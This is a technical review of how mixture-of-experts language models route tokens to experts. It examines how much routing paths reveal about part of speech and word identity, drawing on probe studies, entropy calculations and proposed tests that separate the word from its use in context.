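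| Model | Selected experts | Possible sets per layer | Bits per layer | Layers | Capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral | 2 of 8 | 28 | 4.8 | 32 | 154 bits |
| gpt-oss-20b | 4 of 32 | 35,960 | 15.1 | 24 | 363 bits |
| OLMoE | 8 of 64 | 4.4 billion | 32.0 | 16 | 513 bits |

A path reaches its capacity only if every set is equally common and the layers choose independently, and neither holds in practice. Nuriyev and Kulp counted how often each set occurred at each layer of gpt-oss-20b and computed the entropy,

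H = −Σ p log₂ p

where p is the share of tokens that received a given set. Entropy is lower when some sets are much more common than others. Summed over the 24 layers it came to 206 bits, an average of 8.6 bits per layer instead of the possible 15.1.

Even this is far more than a part-of-speech tag requires. The tag counts that Antoine and colleagues report for their English sample give about 3.4 bits per token by the same formula. A single Mixtral layer has 28 possible expert pairs, so it could in principle distinguish all 15 tags by itself.

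But capacity is not information about the tag. A router that selected experts at random would use its full capacity, and its paths would reveal nothing about grammar. The relevant quantity is the mutual information between tag T and path P,

I(T; P) = H(T) − H(T | P)

which is the uncertainty about the tag minus the uncertainty that remains once the path is known. It can't exceed 3.4 bits here, however large the path's capacity, and it can be zero. Load balancing widens the gap between the two quantities, because it raises entropy whether or not the choices have anything to do with grammar. OLMoE has more than three times Mixtral's capacity, yet Antoine and colleagues' probe predicted tags less accurately from its paths.

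Counting paths will not give the mutual information either. Gu and colleagues recorded the top-1 paths of 7.18 million tokens in a model with 24 layers of 16 experts and found 6.26 million different ones. Most paths in such a sample occur only once, so each seems to determine its tag perfectly, and the same would happen with a random router. Testing a probe on tokens it was not trained on avoids this problem, because the probe can then predict tags only from patterns that many paths share.

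The same data may make paths look more concentrated than they are. Gu and colleagues point out that tokens occupy only a tiny fraction of the roughly 10²⁹ possible paths, but a sample of seven million tokens can occupy at most seven million. Their measured entropy of 22.2 bits is also close to the 22.8 bits that the sample would give if every token had its own path, so the true entropy could be much higher.

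### Why choices at different layers overlap

The 206 bits for gpt-oss-20b are an upper bound, because adding up the entropies of the layers counts shared information more than once. If two layers always made matching choices, each with an entropy of 8.6 bits, the sum would be 17.2 bits, but the pair would hold only 8.6.

We can expect routing choices at different layers to carry overlapping information, because each layer adds to the hidden state instead of replacing it, so the next router receives much of the same input. Nuriyev and Kulp estimated the mutual information between every pair of layers. Layers 1 to 7 shared a lot with one another, while the middle layers, especially around layer 11, shared less with both the early and the late ones. The expert sets at two layers can combine in about 1.3 billion ways, so counts give only rough estimates, which they use mainly for qualitative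 comparison.

Gu and colleagues measured overlap more directly. Experts are numbered arbitrarily within each layer, so they first renumbered each layer's experts to match those of the previous layer as closely as possible. In a model with a separate router for each layer, 62% of top-1 choices then agreed between neighbouring layers. With 16 equally used experts, unrelated choices would agree about 6% of the time. The 62% agreement is hard to reconcile with their informal derivation, which treats the choices of separate routers as nearly independent.

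Ye and colleagues isolated the part of the hidden state that can affect a layer's router and trained probes on it. The probes predicted that layer's top-1 expert about 99% of the time, but the next layer's only about 35% of the time. Later layers therefore add new information, but much less than 8.6 bits each, so 32 layers do not give a path probe 32 independent pieces of evidence about a tag.

### Near-ties and numerical precision

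A path is less stable than the hidden states it comes from. Top-k selection is all or nothing, so a tiny change in a score can swap one expert for another. *RouterInterp* (2026) defines a useful measure of how close a choice was, the routing margin:

mᵢ = gᵢ − τᵢ

Here gᵢ is expert i's logit and τᵢ is the k-th largest logit among the other experts. In the four-expert layer, expert 3 has a logit of 1 for the verb "record". The second-largest logit among the others is 0, so the margin is 1 and the choice is secure. The path would look the same with a margin of 0.0001, even though rounding could then reverse the choice.

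Rounding differs between programs because computers add numbers with limited precision, so the result depends slightly on the order of addition. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers*, ran the same texts through Qwen3-30B-A3B in two software systems, one for generating text and one for training. About 10% of the routers' selections differed, and 94% of tokens had a different expert in at least one layer, so only about 6% of tokens would have the same path in both systems if paths had to match exactly.

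Antoine and colleagues saw much less of this. They loaded their models with 8-bit numbers, and when they repeated the Mixtral runs at half and full precision, the routing was nearly identical. They give no figure, but the difference from Qwen3 is plausible. Qwen3 selects eight of 128 experts in each layer, so scores near the cut-off are probably closer together than among Mixtral's eight experts.

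A flipped expert choice usually does limited harm to a probe. In a multi-hot vector, replacing one expert changes two entries, and overlapping choices at other layers may supply the same information. In a raw list sorted by expert number, the replacement can also move other experts into different columns. A consistent difference between two software systems is a greater risk, so a probe's training and test paths should come from the same software at the same precision.

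## How well routing paths predict parts of speech

Probes given only a token's routing path predicted its part of speech correctly for 75 to 89% of tokens, depending on the model. Always answering "noun", the most common tag, would be right 18% of the time. Antoine and colleagues reported these figures in January 2025 at COLING, a computational linguistics conference.

### Accuracy on six models

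Antoine and colleagues took 5,000 random English sentences from OntoNotes 5.0, an annotated corpus. Mixtral's tokenizer splits these into 116,379 tokens. The researchers ran the sentences through each model, recorded the experts selected at every layer, and trained a separate probe for each model on two-thirds of the tokens. They tested the probes on the remaining third, about 39,000 tokens. Each probe was scikit-learn's neural network with default settings, except for a higher limit on training steps. A second set of probes received only the top expert at each layer.

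| Model | Layers | Experts selected | Active parameters | Accuracy, all selected experts | Accuracy, top expert only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-MoE | 32 | 2 of 16 | 6.6 billion | 89% | 88% |
| DBRX | 40 | 4 of 16 | 36 billion | 86% | 83% |
| Mixtral | 32 | 2 of 8 | 13 billion | 84% | 83% |
| Qwen1.5-MoE | 24 | 4 of 60 | 2.7 billion | 82% | 79% |
| DeepSeek-MoE | 28 | 6 of 64 | 2.8 billion | 80% | 80% |
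| OLMoE | 16 | 8 of 64 | 1 billion | 75% | 72% |

With 39,000 test tokens, the sampling error of each accuracy is only about 0.2 percentage points, so luck in the choice of test tokens can't explain the gaps between models. Retraining a probe from a different random start could also change its accuracy, but the researchers report only one figure per model.

Recording every selected expert instead of just the top one adds at most three points. In DeepSeek-MoE it adds nothing, although the input grows from 28 numbers to 168. Either the other five experts at each layer are mostly redundant with the top one, or this probe can't use the information they add.

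All six probes score below the word-form baseline, which is 91% on this text. Antoine and colleagues consider the probes' task harder because only the baseline is given the word.

The data split makes the task somewhat easier. It assigns individual tokens, rather than whole sentences, to the training and test sets, so "human" can be in one set and the "ities" of the same "humanities" in the other. Some test paths may also be exact copies of training paths, because "The" at the start of a sentence takes the same path every time if the model processes each sentence separately. Only about 4% of the tokens begin a sentence, so these copies can't account for much of the accuracy, but a split by sentence would have been stricter.

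Accuracy also depends mostly on the common tags. Nouns, verbs, proper nouns, prepositions and determiners make up 67% of the sample. Interjections make up only 1.2%, so getting every one wrong would lower a probe's accuracy by at most 1.2 percentage points.

### How closely single experts follow parts of speech

A path probe combines evidence from many experts. To see how much single experts specialize, Antoine and colleagues computed a score for each tag at each layer. They first find the k experts that process the most tokens with that tag, where k is the number of experts the router selects per token. The score is the share of the tag's selections that these experts receive:

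specialization = selections of the tag's k busiest experts / all selections for the tag

Phi-3.5-MoE selects 2 of 16 experts for each token, so any two experts would receive 12.5% of selections if these were spread evenly. For punctuation, two experts receive 84.5% of selections at the layer where this share is highest. In a text with 1,000 punctuation marks, that would be 1,690 of 2,000 selections. Because the model can't select the same expert twice for one token, at least 690 of the marks must go to both experts.

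The 12.5% baseline is too low, though, because the researchers choose the top experts after counting. The k busiest experts always receive at least an even share, so the score can't fall below the baseline even if routing has nothing to do with grammar. Suppose a layer sends each token to one of four experts, which receive 40, 30, 20 and 10% of tokens regardless of tag. The busiest expert then receives 40% of the nouns and 40% of the verbs, so both tags score 15 points above the 25% baseline.

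Chance also raises the score for rare tags. The sample has only 82 symbols. In Qwen1.5-MoE, which selects 4 of 60 experts, even random routing would give the four busiest experts about 12% of the symbols' selections, compared with 6.7% if selections were spread evenly. Antoine and colleagues leave symbols and the catch-all tag X out of their overall scores. Shuffling the tags among the tokens and recomputing the score would give a better baseline.

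Comparing tags within one model avoids much of this problem, because an uneven load raises the scores of all tags. The table gives scores averaged over all layers.

| Tag | Mixtral | Phi-3.5-MoE | Qwen1.5-MoE | OLMoE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Punctuation | 63% | 64% | 57% | 65% |
| Coordinating conjunction | 55% | 55% | 49% | 56% |
| Determiner | 55% | 52% | 44% | 55% |
| Noun | 48% | 45% | 28% | 47% |
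| Verb | 43% | 43% | 29% | 39% |
| Adverb | 41% | 41% | 27% | 36% |
| *Even spread* | 25% | 12.5% | 6.7% | 12.5% |

Punctuation, conjunctions and determiners, which have few distinct words, are concentrated in fewer experts than nouns, verbs and adverbs. Load balancing explains part of the difference. In Qwen1.5-MoE, if every expert received an equal share of all selections, four experts could receive at most 37% of the nouns' selections, so the observed 28% is about three-quarters of the maximum.

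The researchers' other measure, the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, is not affected by how busy an expert is. It compares the mix of tags that an expert processes, p, with the mix in the whole corpus, q:

KL = Σ p(t) ln (p(t) / q(t)), summed over all tags t

An expert scores 0 if its tokens have the same mix of parts of speech as the corpus. Punctuation makes up 9.66% of the sample. If half of an expert's tokens are punctuation and the rest follow the corpus proportions, it scores 0.5 × ln(0.5 / 0.0966) + 0.5 × ln(0.5 / 0.9034) = 0.53. An expert that processed only punctuation would score 2.3.

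| Model | Least specialized expert | Average expert | Most specialized expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-MoE | 0.16 | 0.73 | 1.92 |
| Phi-3.5-MoE | 0.14 | 0.60 | 1.49 |
| DeepSeek-MoE | 0.10 | 0.60 | 1.73 |
| OLMoE | 0.04 | 0.53 | 1.52 |
| Mixtral | 0.11 | 0.23 | 0.40 |
| DBRX | 0.05 | 0.21 | 0.55 |

These figures are also averages over layers. One figure caption in the paper gives the reference as a uniform distribution instead of the corpus, but the averages are more consistent with the corpus. Compared with a uniform distribution, an expert that mirrored the corpus would score 0.38, well above the averages for Mixtral and DBRX.

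Antoine and colleagues find KL divergence hard to interpret because it has no upper limit. But if all experts in a layer are selected equally often, the average divergence equals the mutual information between a token's tag and one of its selected experts, picked at random. Assuming natural logarithms, this is about 0.3 bits per selection in Mixtral and DBRX, 0.8 in OLMoE and 1.1 in Qwen1.5-MoE, compared with 3.4 bits of entropy in the tag. Ye and colleagues cite Antoine and colleagues' study among those that found varied and often weak links between experts and interpretable categories. Weak links are compatible with the success of the path probes because one selection carries little information about the tag, but a path contains 64 to 168 selections.

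### Confusions between tags and differences between layers

The probes often mistook symbols for punctuation or numbers, and adverbs and adjectives for nouns or verbs. The errors on symbols come from fewer than 30 test tokens, so they are weak evidence. Some of the confusion between adjectives and nouns may come from odd labels on word pieces such as "human". OLMoE's probe made more errors across classes, especially on symbols, punctuation and adjectives. In two-dimensional maps of the paths, most tags formed distinct clusters, but OLMoE's were more diffuse.

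Antoine and colleagues tested which layers matter most by retraining the probes as they removed successive layers from the path, starting from either the first or the last. In DBRX, DeepSeek-MoE and Phi-3.5-MoE, removing the first layers reduced accuracy more than removing the last ones. They take this as a sign that earlier layers hold more information about the token. Similarly, parts of speech are usually easy to predict from hidden states in the lower layers.

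Removing layers only measures the information that the remaining layers can't replace. A late layer might predict tags well by itself, yet removing it would not hurt prediction if earlier layers supplied the same information. Training a separate probe on each layer would show how well that layer predicts tags alone.

Routing in early layers may also help predict parts of speech mainly because it identifies the word. *Layer-wise MoE Routing Locality under Shared-Prefix Code Generation* (2026) reports that a token's identity dominates routing in the layers nearest the input, but not in the middle layers.

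### Why OLMoE scores lowest

OLMoE has the fewest layers and the fewest active parameters of the six models, and it ties with DeepSeek-MoE for the most experts per layer. All three differences could lower accuracy. With fewer layers, the path contains fewer routing decisions. A smaller model may separate parts of speech less clearly in its hidden states. The probe also appears to have received raw expert numbers, and if so, their arbitrary order makes prediction harder with 64 experts than with 8 or 16.

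All three models with about 60 experts per layer score below the three with 8 or 16, as we would expect if the raw numbers were the problem. But the models with about 60 experts have fewer layers and fewer active parameters than the others, which could also explain their lower scores.

The KL divergences are better evidence that the encoding lowers OLMoE's score. OLMoE's average expert diverges from the corpus mix more than twice as much as Mixtral's, and its paths contain 128 selections to Mixtral's 64, yet its probe scores nine points lower. Unless OLMoE's selections are far more redundant than Mixtral's, its paths should reveal at least as much about the tags. However, the average gives rarely used experts the same weight as frequently used ones, so it may overstate how much a typical selection reveals.

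Probes that give each expert its own (one-hot) input have worked well on models with many experts. Avinash used such inputs to classify prompts from their routing in a version of OLMoE, and Nuriyev and Kulp recovered most of the words from expert selections in gpt-oss-20b. Neither study predicted parts of speech, so only a rerun of the original experiment with one-hot inputs would show how much the original encoding lowered OLMoE's accuracy. The researchers could also shuffle the expert numbers randomly and retrain the probe several times. If accuracy varied more between shuffles than between ordinary training runs, the arbitrary numbering would be affecting the results.

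Neither test would show whether OLMoE's hidden states separate parts of speech less clearly than those of the larger models. That would take a hidden-state probe on the same tokens, which Antoine and colleagues did not run. Their experiment therefore can't show how much part-of-speech information is lost between the hidden state and the path. They acknowledge that they studied routing only for input text, not generated text, and tested only relatively short English sentences from the domains that OntoNotes covers.

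### Other evidence that routing follows grammar

Researchers had noticed experts that specialize in grammatical categories before anyone trained a probe on routing paths. *ST-MoE* (2022) describes an encoder-decoder model with 32 experts per layer. One expert in the encoder processed verbs such as "died", "fell" and "said", and others processed punctuation, proper names, or conjunctions and articles. In a multilingual version, one expert received both "for" and the French "pour". The researchers picked these examples because they were notable, so the examples don't show how common such experts are. *A Review of Sparse Expert Models in Deep Learning* (2022) calls some of this specialization shallow, including that of experts for articles.

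*ST-MoE* found no meaningful specialization in the decoder. It measured how widely the routers spread sentinel tokens, artificial markers that stand for gaps in the text. The entropy was 3.4 at every decoder layer, close to the 3.5 of an even spread, compared with 1.2 to 2.2 in the encoder. Antoine and colleagues, however, found specialization in all six of their models, which consist only of a decoder, as most of today's language models do. *ST-MoE* suggests an explanation that would apply only to its own training task, which gave the decoder a higher proportion of sentinel tokens and smaller groups of tokens to route.

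Mixtral's developers published an early analysis of routing in a decoder-only model. *Safety-Oriented Routing Analysis of Mixtral MoE Under Benign and Harmful Prompts* (2026) reports that they found the choice of expert often followed syntax more than subject matter, and that consecutive tokens were more likely to go to the same expert in higher layers. This repetition may make late layers less useful for tagging, since neighbouring words usually have different parts of speech.

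Ternovtsii and Bilak (2026) estimated how common grammatical experts are in *Cosine-Similarity Routing with Semantic Anchors for Interpretable Mixture-of-Experts Language Models*. They trained small models with four layers of 256 experts on Wikipedia articles. Some models had ordinary linear routers, and others had cosine routers, which score an expert by the angle between the hidden state and the expert's own vector. Three large language models then classified 2,041 experts based on the ten tokens most characteristic of each. They labeled 44 to 54% of the experts as syntactic (specializing in punctuation, suffixes or function words), 18 to 37% as semantic and the rest as mixed.

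The proportions did not differ significantly between the two kinds of router, so the result is not specific to cosine routing. In the sentence "The film was released in December 1995 and received positive reviews", one model sent "was" mainly to an expert that also processes "had" and "would", and split "in" evenly between two preposition experts. The judges saw lists of tokens without their sentences, so "syntactic" here mostly means that the words most associated with an expert belong to the same class.

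A router could also separate "the" from "hurricane" just because "the" is far more common. Ternovtsii and Bilak tested this in *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts* (2026), using an eight-layer model with cosine routing. They compared function words, such as articles and auxiliaries, with the 50 most frequent content words and with rarer content words. If frequency determined the routing, the model would route the frequent content words like function words. But grouping the tokens by grammar fitted the routing better than grouping them by frequency at all eight layers, and the advantage tended to grow with depth.

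The researchers also compared 15 pairs of function and content words with similar frequencies. The router still separated the two classes at every layer, with silhouette scores of 0.18 to 0.46. (A silhouette score runs from −1 to 1 and is high when items lie closer to their own group than to the other.) Frequency therefore doesn't fully explain the separation, at least in a small model. But separating function words from content words is a much coarser task than predicting 15 tags, and the word alone is usually enough to do it.

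Part of speech correlates with routing even when the router only decides whether a token goes through a layer or skips it. *What Do Mixture-of-Depth Routers Learn?* reports this correlation for routers trained on Gemma 2 2B, a model without experts. The router tended to skip determiners at the shallowest layer studied and to keep them at deeper layers. A count of how many layers each token skipped would hide this pattern, so a probe's input needs to show which layer each decision came from.

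### Labels beyond parts of speech

Routing also varies with distinctions that part-of-speech tags leave out. In *A Declarative-Procedural Perspective on Expert Routing in Bilingual Mixture-of-Experts Language Models*, Gopinath, Raghul and Thenmozhi (2026) trained an English-German model with 86 million parameters and four MoE layers of eight experts. They sorted words into three groups. The lexical group consists mainly of irregular forms such as "went", and the grammatical group of regular past tenses such as "walked" and auxiliaries that agree with their subject. The syntactic group contains words that introduce or head subordinate clauses. "Went" and "walked" are both tagged VERB in the UD scheme, so a part-of-speech probe would not test the difference between them.

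The mutual information between a word's group and the router's weights was highest in the third of the four MoE layers, at 0.115. Three equally common groups have an entropy of ln 3, or about 1.1, so knowing which expert was drawn according to these weights removes about a tenth of the uncertainty about a word's group. Mixtral's average KL divergence of 0.23 is also about a tenth of the entropy of the 15 tags in the same units. The two calculations differ in detail, but both suggest a real, modest link between grammar and any single choice of expert.

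Gopinath and colleagues included controls that the study of routing paths lacks. Random routing gave 0.002, but an untrained router gave 0.027, about a quarter of the trained router's figure. An untrained router still tends to send words with different hidden states to different experts. Some of a path probe's accuracy could therefore come from differences in the hidden states that even an untrained router would pass on.

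The size of the effect depends heavily on training. When the researchers mixed the two languages from the start, the same layer reached 0.26 in one run and 0.11 in another that differed only in its random seed. When they introduced German gradually, the figures were 0.115 and 0.089. They caution that they could not fully separate their groups from the words' identity, frequency and part of speech.

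A single layer can contain both experts for grammar and experts for particular subjects. According to the automatically generated descriptions in *The Expert Strikes Back* (2026), one layer has experts for modal verbs and negatives before an infinitive and for auxiliary verbs followed by certain participles, as well as experts for sports results and bioinformatics terms. The grammatical descriptions refer to constructions, not single parts of speech, so an expert could be highly specialized in grammar and still receive tokens with several different tags.

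Whole paths can also be more specific than a part-of-speech tag. Gu and colleagues examined the most frequent tokens on selected top-1 paths and found that some paths mainly process speech verbs such as "said" and "explained", while others process names, punctuation, time expressions or function words. They found such paths with both ordinary routers and their own design. Other paths group tokens by meaning across languages. When Ye and colleagues grouped tokens that took the same path through nine middle layers of gpt-oss-20b, "cholesterol" and "sugar" were in the same group as the Spanish "grasa" (fat). A part-of-speech probe doesn't distinguish between such groups of nouns, so its accuracy measures only part of what a path reveals about a token.

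The kind of text also affects routing, and this effect seems to be strongest in later layers than the effect of part of speech. Avinash found that expert usage in OLMoE had an average similarity of 0.84 between prompts of the same kind, such as two about code, and 0.62 between prompts of different kinds. Simulated random routing with the same total load per layer gave a value between these, so load balancing alone can't explain the pattern. The gap between the two similarities was smallest in the early layers and widest around layer 13 of 16, whereas in three of the models Antoine and colleagues studied, the early layers mattered more for parts of speech.

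## Whether the path reflects the word itself or its use in context

The word-form baseline, which ignores the rest of the sentence, gets 91% of the tags right on Antoine and colleagues' text and beats all six of their path probes. They still see the probes' accuracy as a sign that the router captures syntax, because the probes get no explicit information about the token's form.

This argument works only if the path doesn't indirectly identify the word. If it does, a probe can learn which paths belong to "concert", predict "noun" for all of them, and score close to the baseline without any information about the sentence.

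### Routing by a fixed table

A router can ignore the hidden state and look up each token's expert in a fixed random table, much like the hash function in the first three MoE layers of DeepSeek-V4-Pro. In *Hash Layers For Large Sparse Models*, Roller, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2021) trained models in which every MoE layer works this way. One of their designs has a vocabulary of 8,008 tokens and five MoE layers, each with 16 experts, of which one is active. How much the path reveals about the token depends on whether the layers share a table.

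| | Same table at every layer | Different table at each layer |
|---|---|---|
| Possible paths | 16 | 16⁵ = 1,048,576 |
| Tokens in the vocabulary per path | about 500 | rarely more than one |
| Perplexity (lower is better) | 23.81 | 23.27 |

With independent random tables, the chance that a given token shares its path with any other is about 8,007 / 1,048,576, or 0.8%, so the path almost always identifies the token. A flexible enough probe could learn the usual tag of every token in its training set and come close to the word-form baseline, even though the router has learned nothing.

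Memorising the tags of individual words would be harder for a linear probe. The one-hot path in this small model has 80 entries, so the probe has only 80 weights per tag to fit 8,008 tokens. But the multi-hot path of Qwen3-30B-A3B has 6,144 entries, so even a linear probe could memorise the tags of thousands of words.

The models performed about as well with fixed tables as with a learned router. With a single MoE layer of 64 experts, Roller and colleagues measured a perplexity of 23.23 with the tables, 23.73 with a learned router, and 24.96 for the same network without experts. With five layers of 16 experts, the learned router did slightly better than the tables (22.93 against 23.27). Tables that sent similar tokens to the same expert did worse than random ones. A model can therefore make good use of its experts without grouping words by grammar, though the models tested were small.

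Roller and colleagues also trained a router whose only input was a learned vector for the current token. It did slightly better than the ordinary learned router, with a perplexity of 23.43 for a layer of 64 experts. A router like this could learn to send most nouns to some experts and most verbs to others, and its paths would then reflect grammatical categories. But it would still route "record" the same way in "she broke the record" and "they record the concert".

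### How much of the word a path reveals

Early evidence suggested that learned routers behave much like fixed lookup tables from tokens to experts. In *OpenMoE*, Xue, Zheng and colleagues (2024) trained a family of open MoE models and plotted which experts processed particular tokens in the third MoE layer. Tokens such as "ed" and "an" went to only a few experts, although they occur in very different sentences. Xue and colleagues called this context-independent specialization and found that the token-to-expert assignments formed early in training and barely changed afterwards.

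Some of the groups look grammatical. The ten tokens that one expert processed most included "can", "will" and "would", and another expert's list included "have", "has" and "had". A path probe could use such groups to recognise verbs, even if each of these words took the same path in every sentence.

Xue and colleagues saw the same pattern in DeepSeek-MoE but not in Mixtral. They suggest that Mixtral began as a trained model without experts, so its hidden states may have depended on context before its routers existed. Antoine and colleagues' probe reached 84% on Mixtral and 80% on DeepSeek-MoE, so strong ties between tokens and experts don't seem necessary for predicting tags. The two models differ in too many other ways to support a stronger conclusion.

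Nuriyev and Kulp trained a small neural network to predict each token from its path through gpt-oss-20b, choosing from a vocabulary of 201,088 entries. Its top prediction was correct for 63.1% of tokens, and its top ten predictions included the correct token for 84.3%. A second network, given the paths of 32 consecutive tokens together, predicted 91.2% of the tokens correctly.

The 63.1% figure is the relevant one for part-of-speech probes because they get one path at a time. The second network can also use the paths of neighbouring tokens and patterns in which words tend to occur together. A probe can predict a tag without identifying the exact word. If a path narrows the word down to ten candidates and nine of them are usually nouns, "noun" is a good guess.

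Antoine and colleagues' probes may have extracted much less of this information because they were trained on about 78,000 tokens, while Nuriyev and Kulp collected paths for 100 million. Most English words are rare, so 78,000 tokens would contain few or no examples of many of them. The 63.1% is evidence that one model's paths contain a lot of information about words, but it doesn't show that the part-of-speech probes relied on that information.

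### The same token in different contexts

Several studies have found that the same word can take different paths in different sentences, so routing doesn't depend only on the token.

Arnold, Fietta and Yesilbas (2024), in *Routing in Sparsely-gated Language Models responds to Context*, studied Switch Transformers, encoder-decoder models with 8 to 128 experts per layer. They took pairs of words that people had rated for similarity and measured how similar the router's probabilities were for the two words, first alone and then in sentences.

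In the encoder, the average correlation between routing similarity and human ratings rose from 0.28 without context to 0.38 with it. In the decoder, it rose only from 0.21 to 0.23, and the results varied widely. Adding context lowered the decoder's correlation from 0.30 to 0.15 with 32 experts but raised it from 0.14 to 0.26 with 128 experts.

Most of those pairs consist of two different words. Arnold and colleagues therefore also used Words in Context (WiC), a dataset of sentence pairs in which the same word has either the same meaning or two different meanings. Routing was more similar when the meaning was the same. This effect was larger in the encoder than in the decoder, and it peaked in the encoder's middle layers. The same-meaning and different-meaning pairs still overlapped a lot, so many words with different meanings were routed similarly.

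Olson, Ratzlaff and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Specialization in MoE Appears with Scale*, used 1,000 WiC pairs to test much larger models: two versions of Mixtral, and DeepSeek-R1, which selects 8 of 256 experts per layer. They counted the experts that the two uses of a word shared and corrected for chance:

score = (observed overlap − expected overlap) / (maximum overlap − expected overlap)

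In DeepSeek-R1, two random selections would share 8 × 8 / 256 = 0.25 experts on average. If two uses of a word share four experts, the score is (4 − 0.25) / (8 − 0.25) = 0.48.

Scores were lower in all three models when the meanings differed (p < 0.001). The gap widened in the middle layers and was largest in DeepSeek-R1. However, the researchers asked the model to define the word and started its answer with a sentence that repeats the word. This directs the model towards the meaning, so routing may depend less on word sense in ordinary text. Sentences that use a word in the same sense are also more likely to share a topic, which could explain some of the gap.

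The published version, *Probing Semantic Routing in Large Mixture-of-Expert Models* (2025), adds an experiment that keeps the sentence fixed and replaces the word with a similar or dissimilar one. Meaning significantly affected routing in this experiment too. But words with similar meanings tend to have similar initial vectors, so a router that received only the current token could also produce this result.

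Wang and colleagues put "apple" into an everyday text and a programming text and compared the experts that gpt-oss-20b selected for it. The overlap was high in the first layer and lower in later ones. They considered this at odds with the OpenMoE results of Xue and colleagues, which they attributed to insufficient training. That explanation may be right, but Xue and colleagues saw almost no change in how tokens were tied to experts across checkpoints from different stages of training.

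Ternovtsii and Bilak compared the experts selected for "bank" in "muddy river bank" and "The central bank". They used one of their small models with cosine routers, which selects four experts at each of three successive steps within a layer. They report overlaps of 14.3%, 14.3% and 33.3%, calculated as the number of shared experts divided by the number of distinct experts across the two selections. These percentages correspond to one, one and two shared experts. Two random selections from 1,024 experts would almost never share any, so this example shows an influence of the word itself, although they present it as evidence for context. It covers only one pair of phrases.

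Ye and colleagues plotted the paths of 500 colons through the 48 layers of Qwen3-30B-A3B. The colons came from type annotations in code, sentences that introduce a list, and times such as 09:30. The paths for each use formed a visibly separate bundle. If routing depended only on the token, all 500 colons would have followed the same path. But the three kinds of text differ in much more than the colon's role, so the paths may partly reflect whether the text is code, prose or a schedule.

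The colon is punctuation in all three uses, and "bank" is a noun in both. These studies show that context affects routing, but not that this effect separates parts of speech. A path could closely reflect a text's topic and still not distinguish the noun "record" from the verb.

Two recent studies show that context can strongly affect routing even when the token stays the same. In *Does the Same Token Mean the Same State?* (2026), the experts active when a model produced a given token differed depending on the problem it was solving, the text it had already written and its reasoning-effort setting. *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (2026) examined individual neurons inside the experts, comparing 18 groups of texts using only the tokens that appeared in every group. The same tokens selected different neurons in different subject areas, but token identity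 also explained part of the overlap between areas. Only 6 to 11 distinct tokens appeared in every group, so the result covers only a few very common tokens.

Position in the text may also influence the path. In *On the Spatial Structure of Mixture-of-Experts in Transformers*, Bershatsky and Oseledets (2025) trained a linear classifier on the vectors that enter OLMoE's first router. It predicted whether a token was in the first or second half of a 256-token sequence with 91.7% accuracy, but identified the exact position only 3.6% of the time (chance is 0.4%) and could not distinguish odd positions from even ones. Rough position is therefore available to the router, but the classifier never received the expert choices, so the result doesn't show that the router uses it. Rough position would help little with tagging anyway, since nouns and verbs occur throughout a text.

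### How coarse choices add up to a word

Ye and colleagues also found very different words on the same path through the middle layers of gpt-oss-20b. Besides the group with "cholesterol" and "grasa", one group contained "Exhibition", "Showcase" and Chinese words for exhibitions, and another contained "overseas" and two Chinese words for it. *Understanding Multilingualism in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs* (2026) reports a compatible pattern over whole texts, with routing in different languages more similar in the middle layers than in the early and late ones.

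Paths can group different words together and still reveal the exact word, which may explain the apparent conflict between this result and Nuriyev and Kulp's for the same model. Suppose, for example, that a model has three layers with two experts each. The first layer separates nouns from verbs, the second separates music from food, and the third separates basic forms from plurals and past tenses.

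| Word | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| song | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| songs | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| meal | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| meals | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| sing | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| sang | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| eat | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| ate | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Every expert processes four of the eight words, so no single choice identifies a word, but the three choices together always do. "Song" and "songs" take the same path through the first two layers.

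In general, the information that a path P contains about a word W is the sum of what each layer adds to the layers before it:

I(W; P) = I(W; S₁) + I(W; S₂ | S₁) + … + I(W; S_L | S₁, …, S_L₋₁)

Identifying one of 201,088 tokens takes at most log₂ 201,088 = 17.6 bits, or an average of 0.73 new bits from each of the 24 layers of gpt-oss-20b. The entropy of the expert choices averages 8.6 bits per layer, so each choice could depend mostly on other things, such as topic or grammar, and the whole path could still identify the token.

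Ye and colleagues' paths included one expert per layer across nine middle layers, while Nuriyev and Kulp's included all four experts in each of 24 layers. Ye and colleagues found that token identity lies mostly in the part of the hidden state that the router cannot use, especially in the middle layers, and is more available to the router in the earliest and final layers. Nuriyev and Kulp's network may therefore have relied heavily on the first and last layers, though they did not test it on a subset of layers.

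The example with eight words also shows why high accuracy is hard to interpret. A probe could get every tag right either by learning that expert 1 in the first layer means "noun" or by memorising the eight paths. If "eat" were removed from the training data, a probe that had learned the rule would still tag it as a verb, but one that had memorised the paths would have to guess.

### Tests that separate the word from its use

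The same idea works for a real model if the probe is trained without certain words and tested only on those. If a fixed random table set the paths, the paths of new words would be unrelated to their tags, and the probe could do no better than always guessing the most common tag. If the probe does much better than that, the paths of words in the same category must share something.

This test needs some care.

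- Researchers should hold out every form of a word together. If "records" stays in the training set, its path may be similar enough to that of "record" to help the probe.
- They should also hold out tokens, not only words. If "humanities" is only in the test set but "universities" is in the training set, the probe may recognise the shared piece "ities". Using only words that consist of a single token avoids this problem.
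- The test suits nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs best. English has so few determiners that holding out "the" would remove a large part of the category.

Even if the probe correctly tags words that were not in its training data, routing may not depend on context. A router that uses only the current token could send all the words that are usually verbs to similar experts. The probe would then predict a new word's usual tag, but it would give "record" the same tag whether it was used as a noun or a verb.

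Testing for context requires words that take more than one tag. Suppose "record" occurs 100 times in the test set, 70 times as a noun and 30 times as a verb. A probe that uses only the word's identity gets 70% right by always predicting "noun", but its average accuracy across the two tags is only 50%, the same as guessing. If a path probe gets 60 of the nouns and 24 of the verbs right, its average is 83%, and the extra accuracy must come from context.

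The next table shows how well a good probe could do with each kind of router, if the path has enough capacity to identify the token.

| What the router uses | All tokens, ordinary split | Words held out of training | Ambiguous words, average over two tags |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed random table | close to the baseline | no better than the most common tag | 50% |
| A learned vector for the token | close to the baseline | can be high | 50% |
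| A hidden state that includes context | can exceed the baseline | can be high | can exceed 50% |

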